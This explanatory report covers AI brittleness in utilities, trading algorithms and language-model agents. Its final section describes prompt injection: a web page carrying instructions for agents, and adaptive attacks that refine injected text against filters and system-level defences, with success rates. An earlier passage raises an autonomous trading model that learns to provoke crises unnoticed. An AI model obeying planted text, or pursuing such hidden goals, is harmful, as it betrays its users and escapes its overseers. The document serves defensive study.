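The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not show how common each is. Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a number or flag a fault. Language models are more typical of the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

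An AI system high in the control hierarchy can influence more equipment, but its output usually passes through more people and machines before it affects that equipment. A model inside a programmable logic controller (PLC) can act in a fraction of a second, but it may control only one pump. The riskiest system would combine wide reach with speed, sending commands to equipment across a whole region with no person in between.

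### What utilities use AI for

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they had 60 days to reply and also had to disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The commission's concerns included cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". Walton's (2026) *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* reports that the commission also saw a risk in utilities' growing dependence on AI. The order opened an inquiry, so it shows that regulators are worried but does not show that any utility's AI has failed.

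New York's utilities and regulators have so far described fairly modest uses of AI. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, mapping, inspections and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data and decide where to manage vegetation. National Grid uses a system from GridCARE to find spare capacity for connecting large customers. In South Carolina, the utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI forecasting.

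*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) also names demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities as current applications. Wilden reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but a utility that cannot reconstruct a mistake will have trouble telling a random slip from a blind spot that will cause the same mistake again.

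The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). An interconnection study checks whether the grid can cope with a new power station or large customer. Engineers have time to check such a study before construction begins, but an operator who gets AI advice during an emergency may have only minutes to check it.

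Operators also use AI to detect intruders and faults. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports a survey of industrial companies in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for operational technology (OT) cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several purposes. Nozomi, which sells security products for industrial networks, helped pay for the survey. The 87.7% includes companies that were only planning to use AI, so it is weak evidence of how many plants rely on it.

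Less is publicly known about AI that acts on equipment. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that early adopters are moving AI "into the control loop". A control loop is the repeating cycle in which a system measures a process, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment. He adds that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms, but he does not name the companies. Dragos sells monitoring for such sites, so Lee has a commercial reason to stress the risk.

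Utilities already use deep learning for two of the uses on Utility Dive's list, demand response and aggregation. In demand response, a utility gets customers to use less power at busy times. In aggregation, it runs many small batteries or solar panels together as if they were one power station. In both, the software may only recommend what to switch or may do the switching itself, and the consequences of an error are quite different depending on which it does.

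Vendors do not generally present AI as a replacement for conventional control. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which sells power plant equipment, argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*). If utilities follow this advice, conventional controllers will remain between the AI and the machinery.

### How a wrong output could become an outage

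An AI system that only gives advice can still contribute to a power shortage. For example, it might forecast that demand on a grid will peak at 30,000 megawatts (MW) the next evening, and the operator might schedule enough power stations to supply that, plus 2,000 MW in reserve. If the day is hotter than any in the model's training data and demand reaches 33,000 MW, it will exceed the scheduled supply by 1,000 MW.

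Several things could prevent an outage. Staff might notice beforehand that the forecast looks low for such a hot day, or that another model gives a different forecast. If nobody does, demand will start to exceed the forecast during the day. The operator then has some hours to start spare power stations, buy electricity from neighbouring grids and pay factories to use less.

The reserve covers 2,000 MW of the 3,000 MW error. If these measures provide only 600 MW of the remaining 1,000 MW, the operator has to disconnect 400 MW of demand, perhaps by cutting off neighbourhoods in turn. This outage affects only about 1.2% of demand, and the operator controls where it happens.

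The operator would be in more trouble if neighbouring grids used the same forecasting model, because they would also have underestimated demand in the heatwave and would have little power to sell. A utility could easily overlook this kind of correlated failure if it tested the model only on its own past demand.

An AI system might directly control 300 large batteries around the grid, each supplying 5 MW. If an unfamiliar combination of readings caused it to stop them all at once, the grid would lose 1,500 MW within seconds, about as much as when a large power station fails.

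Each battery's local controller should reject commands that exceed safe limits, and its protective relay, which trips a circuit breaker when it detects a dangerous current or voltage, should disconnect the battery if it develops a fault. But stopping is normal and safe for a battery, so neither device would intervene to protect the grid's supply.

The next defence is the grid's fast reserve, which operators usually keep large enough to cover the sudden loss of their largest single source of power. If the reserve exceeds 1,500 MW, customers may notice nothing. Otherwise, the grid's frequency falls, because generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, and relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse. This happens too quickly for anyone in the control room to correct the AI's mistake.

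Water systems usually allow more time than power grids to catch an error. Suppose a learned model sets the dose of disinfectant at a treatment works, and a dirty disinfectant sensor reads too high, so the model reduces the dose. A fixed minimum in the local controller can keep the dose from falling too far, and a separate sensor can raise an alarm. Treated water often sits in tanks for hours before it reaches customers, which gives staff a chance to find the problem with a laboratory test.

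These protections work best against large errors. A dose slightly too low but still above the minimum might continue for days. If the alarm uses the same dirty sensor as the model, it will miss the problem too.

An AI system that only raises alarms can also do harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. Even a highly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a plant once a minute and correctly stays silent in 99.99% of the minutes without a fault. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector will raise about 53 false alarms. If the plant has two real faults that year and the detector catches both, only 2 of its 55 alarms are genuine, and operators might reasonably start to ignore it.

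The agencies point out that operators who trust a detector too much may miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it. If staff have stopped looking at the readings themselves, a detector with a blind spot could leave a plant worse off than having no detector at all.

### Easier ways to attack a utility

Many security specialists would say that AI brittleness is not the main danger, because attackers already have simpler methods, and there is good evidence for this view. In a 2025 survey of 330 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company, 22% had had an incident in their control systems in the previous year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and 38% involved ransomware, malicious software that locks up computers until the victim pays (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*).

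Defences against outside access were often basic. Almost a third of respondents had no formal central list of the points where people could connect to their control systems remotely. At most 13% had fully introduced measures such as recording remote sessions or approving them in real time. The most common reason for not having full controls was a lack of staff, time and money, followed by old equipment that did not support them.

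In the 2026 survey, the share of organisations with an incident rose to 34%. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that stolen or misused login details and ransomware were each involved in 31% of incidents, and a firewall or other device at the edge of the network in 24%. Dragos found that industrial ransomware rose by 11% in the third quarter of 2026 and drew attention to flaws in edge devices (Mooney, 2026, *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*).

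States have also attacked power systems without needing to exploit AI's blind spots. Lee's article for the World Economic Forum describes ELECTRUM, a group that attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In December 2025 it attacked energy systems in Poland, including those that manage renewable power. Lee notes that companies are adopting AI to optimise this kind of infrastructure, but he does not suggest that the attackers exploited any AI.

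An attacker who has broken into a control network can often send commands directly to the equipment, so they have little reason to trick an AI system into sending them. Finding a blind spot may also take long practice against a copy of the system, as it did with KataGo, and few outsiders could get a copy of a utility's control software.

The objection is weaker where an AI system relies on information from outside the utility. A demand forecast may depend on weather data that the utility does not produce, so someone could corrupt that data without entering the utility's network. Imgrund and colleagues simulated such an attack on GenCast, though probably only a state could carry one out. Even then, the utility's reserves and staff might prevent an outage.

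Attackers' use of AI mostly strengthens the objection. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry, government and security, reports that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. This makes the ordinary routes of attack easier too, so a utility with a limited budget would be sensible to secure its remote access before worrying about someone searching for blind spots in its forecasting model.

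Better passwords can help prevent attacks, but a heatwave or a faulty sensor can trigger a blind spot in an AI control system without any attacker.

Hinton and Lee attribute none of the incidents they describe to an AI system's blind spot, and neither does Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. This is some evidence that blind spots have rarely or never caused outages, as one would expect if most AI at utilities only gives advice. The evidence is weak, however, because these accounts are about cyberattacks and might not include an outage that began with a bad forecast.

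Investigators might also fail to recognise such an outage. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises findings from Dragos. In 2025, 30% of Dragos's investigations began with someone's hunch that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. If a utility also cannot reconstruct what its AI did, it could easily blame the outage on faulty equipment or a careless operator.

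### Whether plants can still run by hand

Another reply to the objection is that utilities are becoming more dependent on automation, which will make any failure of it harder to recover from, whatever the cause. The best supporting figure comes from the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, which Jason Christopher presented on 10 November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central SCADA or DCS control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026) reports the results in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*.

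| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

Some of the other 85% may still be able to run their plants by hand. A third of respondents thought they could partly do it. The most common answer was that they did not know, and some of those respondents may work at plants that would manage well. But a plant that has never tried manual operation risks discovering during an emergency that it can't do it.

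Two days is also short compared with many real disruptions. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. So at least 42% of the incidents lasted at least four times the survey's 48 hours. Even some of the "fully capable" plants might struggle to find enough staff to work by hand for a month.

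Senior security executives, whom SANS surveyed separately, were more confident. When asked what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their company's office computers, every executive who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and SANS did not publish the number of executives, so the contrast is only suggestive. Only 14% of the executives reported routine technical checks, so their confidence was based on little testing.

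The survey has other limits. It collected people's opinions of their own plants, not measured results. Seven security vendors sponsored it, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. It also covered many industries besides power and water.

The finding that 15% were fully able to work by hand for over two days also does not show that manual skills are declining. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack, but having such a plan is a much lower standard.

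The question was about losing central control altogether, not about AI, and this is the most important limit for the argument about brittleness. Losing an AI adviser is much less serious. If a learned demand forecast fails, the control room still works, and the operator can go back to an older statistical model or to the demand on a similar day last year. The 15% figure therefore probably underestimates how many plants could cope without their AI systems today.

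The figure would become more relevant if AI took over the control loop. The fallback might then be conventional control software or manual operation, and either would work only if the utility had maintained it and staff still knew how to use it. The loss of manual skills that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about could happen gradually, without anyone deciding to give up the fallback, because the better the AI performs, the less often staff have to take over and practice those skills.

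Staff shortages could speed this up. In the survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Muncaster reports that a third were deploying AI or other automation to cope with possible shortages. This may be the best option for a utility that cannot hire enough people. But if AI makes up for missing experts, there may be nobody left who can do the job without it. For now, the most common such investment is in detecting threats and anomalies, which does not replace operators who know how to work the valves.

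Dependence on suppliers is a related problem. Hinton reports that only 10% of respondents thought they could carry on indefinitely without their main automation vendor, and that 58% expected operations to stop within a year. Most expected changing vendors to take one to five years. In a World Economic Forum article, Lee worries that a fall in the AI market could suddenly leave operators without AI products they rely on. Operators would then need the same fallback as they would for a failure caused by a blind spot.

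Testing recovery plans seems to help. Among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in their wider disaster planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, and organisations that test their plans may also be better run in other ways. Only 29% tested every year, and 16% had never formally tested. Executives said office IT security staff had to attend 83% of drills, while plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant by hand, had to attend only 58%.

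## Trading algorithms exploited by people

People have already made money from the predictable mistakes of trading algorithms. They needed no special access, because anyone with a brokerage account can trade against one on an exchange.

The systems in the best-documented cases could change a price or send an order far faster than a person, but they followed fairly simple rules that their owners had written and did not surpass human judgement. We therefore can't use these cases to learn whether greater skill removes blind spots, as we can with the Go experiments. They are better evidence of how easily outsiders find a flaw, how long they can use it, and how far the damage spreads. Those things depend heavily on how markets work, whatever kind of software is trading. Still, a flaw in a learned model might be harder to find and correct than a flaw in a written rule.

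### Two day traders and a pricing robot

Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. The program continuously offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders profited from a flaw in how it set those prices. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The other details come from *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett).

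The program changed its prices after every trade, whatever the trade's size, so even a small purchase raised them. According to the judgment, each man would buy a fairly large block of shares, make several small purchases that pushed the program's prices up, and then sell the shares back to it. Sometimes they did the reverse. This worked partly because few other people traded these shares and a whole sequence took only a few minutes.

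The adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million games of practice. By contrast, according to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the robot was fairly obvious: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it ..." He and Veiby did not know each other and found the flaw separately, which also suggests that it was easy to find.

Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances and the other with 30. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, together worth about $75,000 at the time. Each man averaged less than 6,000 kroner per instance, and they sometimes lost money.

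The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December 2007. A staff member took on the case in February, and on 14 March the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because activity was so heavy. The last instance in the charges was on 31 March, so the men could keep using the flaw for months after the first alarm.

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecutors appealed. On 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

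All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. They disagreed about an unwritten exception in Norwegian law for conduct that a statute's wording covers but legislators did not mean to punish. The majority applied the exception, though with some doubt. Expert witnesses had told the court that the market generally accepted such trading. The men had acted openly, given no false information and traded on too small a scale to do the market much harm. The Supreme Court of Norway wrote in its English summary that they "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

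The majority also pointed out that a firm might reasonably choose an imperfect program and accept some losses to people who learn how it trades, if a better program would cost more. That choice is sensible when the firm bears the losses itself, but the minority noted that a manager at another bank, DnB NOR, had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

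The minority argued mainly that the men had no legitimate reason for their trades, because they had created artificial prices only to profit from them. It also rejected the defence's argument that the men had simply taken advantage of a bad trader. A human trader who kept losing money this way would soon realise it and stop. The program, like the Go bot that Pelrine beat, could not correct itself, so it went on setting artificial prices until the people responsible for it noticed.

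The ruling left the law uncertain. In *Robotsaken*, a talk given a month later, the prosecutor Knudsen (2012) asked whether people were now free to manipulate a market whenever the other party was a robot. He stressed that each case would depend on its facts, that the majority had been in doubt, and that the minority had disagreed.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of this in the next fifteen minutes, and no news could explain the pattern (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

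The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the market events of 6 May 2010. They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The findings centre on one investment firm's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index and worth about $4.1 billion. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, adds that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

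The firm's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on most days, when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were quickly reselling the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. Volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

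The algorithm sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same firm had earlier made a sale of similar size, using manual trading and programs that took account of price, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The official account therefore explains the events without an adversary. A rule that worked in ordinary conditions failed in unusual ones, and other traders' reactions made the failure worse.

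In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used detailed trading records to examine the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. They found that these firms traded much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. A large, brief imbalance between long-term sellers and long-term buyers triggered it.

A different explanation appeared in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means trying to mislead other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The official report had not mentioned Sarao, but the CFTC alleged that his large sell orders had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

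Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that the charges included contributing to the crash. He agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*, and to pay a civil penalty of $25.7 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in Chicago*. He had already spent four months in jail, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats.

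Aldrich and his co-authors, including a former SEC commissioner, studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016) and that the data were consistent with the regulators' original explanation.

His later guilty plea established that he broke the law, but no trial had to measure how far his orders moved the price. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing over five years, and the market did not collapse like this on his other trading days, so his orders were probably not enough to cause the collapse on their own. They may still have made a fragile market slightly worse.

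### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 without anybody exploiting it. According to a 2013 SEC order, a technician did not copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. That server still held an old, unused function, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on.

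When trading opened, the old function started sending orders without tracking which ones had already been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers fail in the same way. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

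Knight's loss was thousands of times larger than Timber Hill's. Someone who profits from a flaw has reason to keep the damage small enough that the owner doesn't notice, but nothing limits an accident in this way. Some adversaries, such as a hostile state, might want the damage itself. But for trading systems, the record gives at least as much reason to worry about accidents as about people seeking profit.

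### How an error spreads and what a halt does

One firm's error changes a price that every other firm sees. In the Flash Crash, traders who profit from gaps between related prices bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. Many market makers' programs then stopped trading because prices were moving strangely, which left fewer buyers.

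A simple model shows how such reactions can multiply an error. Suppose that a mistaken order lowers a price by d, and that every fall of 1% leads other firms to sell enough to lower it by a further k%. The total fall is

d(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = d / (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1

If d is 1% and k is 0.5, the price falls by 2%. If k is 0.9, it falls by 10%. If k is 1 or more, each fall causes another at least as large until something interrupts the selling. In a real market, k changes from moment to moment and rises as buyers withdraw.

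A trading halt interrupts the cycle and gives buyers time to return. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the index futures for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by letting traders enter and change orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also reported that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

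Individual shares had no such pause, and some briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The SEC and the exchanges then tried a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes, and later replaced it with limits on how far a share can trade from its recent average price.

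Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds that held shares they could not trade. Halts are triggered by price moves, so they can miss an error spread thinly over many shares. A halt also protects the market better than it protects the firm at fault. Knight needed a way to switch off its own system, which its staff took 45 minutes to stop.

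### Firms that rely on similar models

Regulators worry that AI could lead many firms to react to a shock in the same way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how this could happen if firms used the same few models or datasets, or designed their models alike. The firms might then hold similar investments and all sell at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised the same concern in November 2024.

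In the model above, a shock grows more when firms react in the same way. Suppose that ten firms trade in a market, and that each one's reaction to a 1% fall moves the price by 0.09%. If seven of them sell and three buy, k is 0.36 and an initial fall of 1% grows to about 1.6%. If all ten sell, k is 0.9 and the same shock grows to 10%. Each firm's reaction is the same size in both cases, and a supervisor who examined any one firm alone might consider it safe.

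Using different models would not necessarily prevent this. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), outside experts said that firms can fail together "even where the underlying AI models differ", because they may share other dependencies and act at similar speed. AI could also make markets steadier in some ways. The Bank suggests that better use of data could leave fewer firms exposed to sudden price moves, and cites the FSB's point that investment managers could offer clients more varied portfolios.

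The Bank raises a second possibility, closer to the Norwegian case. An autonomous trading model might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies, or learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make a crisis more likely, without its managers intending or noticing it. The Norwegian judges who acquitted Larsen and Veiby relied partly on how little harm two small traders could do. That reasoning would be much weaker if a large firm's model did the same across thousands of shares.

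There is little evidence that AI models control enough trading for this to happen yet. In April 2025 the Bank reported that trading firms widely used established methods, such as decision trees, to adjust their algorithms, but that autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread. It also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of patents filed by high-frequency or algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. However, patents indicate firms' interest in AI rather than how much they trade with it.

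A year later the Bank's view had changed only slightly. Breeden (2026), its deputy governor, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced AI in a way that would endanger the whole system. She expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more of it. She did not estimate what share of trading such models control. The FSB had found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring firms' use of AI, so a reliable figure may not exist.

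Breeden was replying to a committee of the British Parliament, which had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. She rejected the description but agreed that such tests are useful. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents trading with one another, to find out when the agents start to behave alike and what might prevent it. Simulations can reveal dangerous combinations before they occur in a real market, but regulators can't judge how likely those combinations are without knowing which models firms use and how much trading they control.

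## Language-model agents used by very many people

Huge numbers of people use agents that run on the same language model, whereas trading firms may rely on similar ones. An adversary who finds a blind spot in the shared model can try to exploit it against many people at once.

The best agents are superhuman at some tasks and well short of it at others. The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In earlier testing, the model helped the company's engineers put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took 30 hours according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's page *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. It scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.3% on the Remote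 Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

### How a web page can give an agent orders

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the user's request and chooses a tool, such as a web browser or an email program. The model reads the tool's results before choosing the next step, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the rest.

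Suppose someone asks an agent for a pancake recipe, and the agent finds a web page where a prankster has added a line asking AI readers to finish with a joke about penguins. If the agent includes the joke in its answer, the prompt injection has worked. The prankster only had to put text where the agent would read it, and needed no access to the agent or its user. The joke is harmless, but an agent that can send email or pay bills might follow a harmful instruction just as readily.

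Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for data such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the comparison was misleading. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that prompt injection may be much worse and harder to counter. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency thought it might never be properly mitigated.

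The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable". It advises designers to assume an attacker could do whatever the agent's tools allow, and to rely more on fixed rules outside the model to limit its actions. That December, OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

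### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried three main kinds of defence. Filters scan what the agent is about to read and remove anything that looks like an injection. Prompt-level defences help the model tell that text apart from the user's request, for example by marking the text as untrusted or repeating the request after it. System-level defences mostly limit what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read.

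In the pancake example, a filter would try to delete the prankster's line, and a prompt-level defence would remind the model that the user only wanted a recipe. A system-level defence might let the agent only read web pages, since finding a recipe requires no other tool. That limit would block an instruction to send an email but not the penguin joke.

Many of these defences did well in tests against a fixed list of hand-written attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks. Their attackers knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computing power and access to the model's weights. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against many of the defences.

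Few real attackers have all those advantages. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against a weaker attacker. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated banking, travel, shopping and other services, and planted an unwanted instruction in something the agents would read. A separate language model then had six rounds to improve each instruction. They told it only how often each version worked, not which defence it faced.

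The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, much as the repaired Go programs beat the old adversary but lost to new ones. The filters still helped, since adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an agent with no defence.

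Filters also made the agents less useful, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. With no attack under way, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

The system-level defences generally held up better. Progent, which restricts an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, kept the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7%. Two others, CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of information came from. ROPE lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value can be traced back to the user. Rewording a malicious instruction does not help the attacker here, because the check does not depend on the wording.

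This protection depends on somebody writing the rules correctly, and it can also reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. Progent and ROPE reduced that share by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which uses a language model as part of its checks, reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

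Limiting what an agent can do also does little to prevent false answers. If injected text causes an agent to recommend a bad hotel, the agent has used no forbidden tool, and the user may book the hotel without suspecting anything.

### Requests that leave the decision to someone else's text

Ma and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended heavily on how much the user's request left open. They sorted requests into three groups. A fully specified request, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, gives the action and all its details. Other requests name the action but leave details to a document, as when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The vaguest requests leave even the action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list.

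When GPT-4o-mini had no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the vaguest requests and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack in every group, but the gap returned under the adaptive attack, which succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the vaguest requests and 17.3% with fully specified ones.

Malicious instructions are harder to filter out when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the legitimate and malicious ones may look alike. This matters for large-scale use because people mostly use agents to avoid spelling out every step.

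Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many of the vaguest tasks, Progent and DRIFT did this by giving the agent read-only access. Some of the safety therefore comes from the agent doing less work, since a read-only agent can't complete much of a to-do list.

Several of the researchers behind AutoDojo also helped create PIGuard, DRIFT or ROPE. This gives them a reason to favour their own defences, although PIGuard did poorly in the test. The main results also come from small or fairly old models, which is a more important limitation. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so some models resist many injections by themselves.

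### How well newer models resist

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a large public prompt-injection contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Contestants tried to make an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The research team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

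Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of injection attacks. Developers report their results on it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for the Claude models, from The Decoder.

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
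| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The two companies may have used different editions of the benchmark or different safeguards, so small gaps between their models mean little. Even Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, differ by 0.2 points. Anthropic has since released newer models, and a review of the system card *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to injection improved again in Fable 5.1.

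Both companies made large improvements. But OpenAI's test of Astra used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release in September. The score therefore measures how well Astra resists attacks devised for earlier models. An attacker who practised on Astra itself might do better, as the adaptive attacker did against PIGuard.

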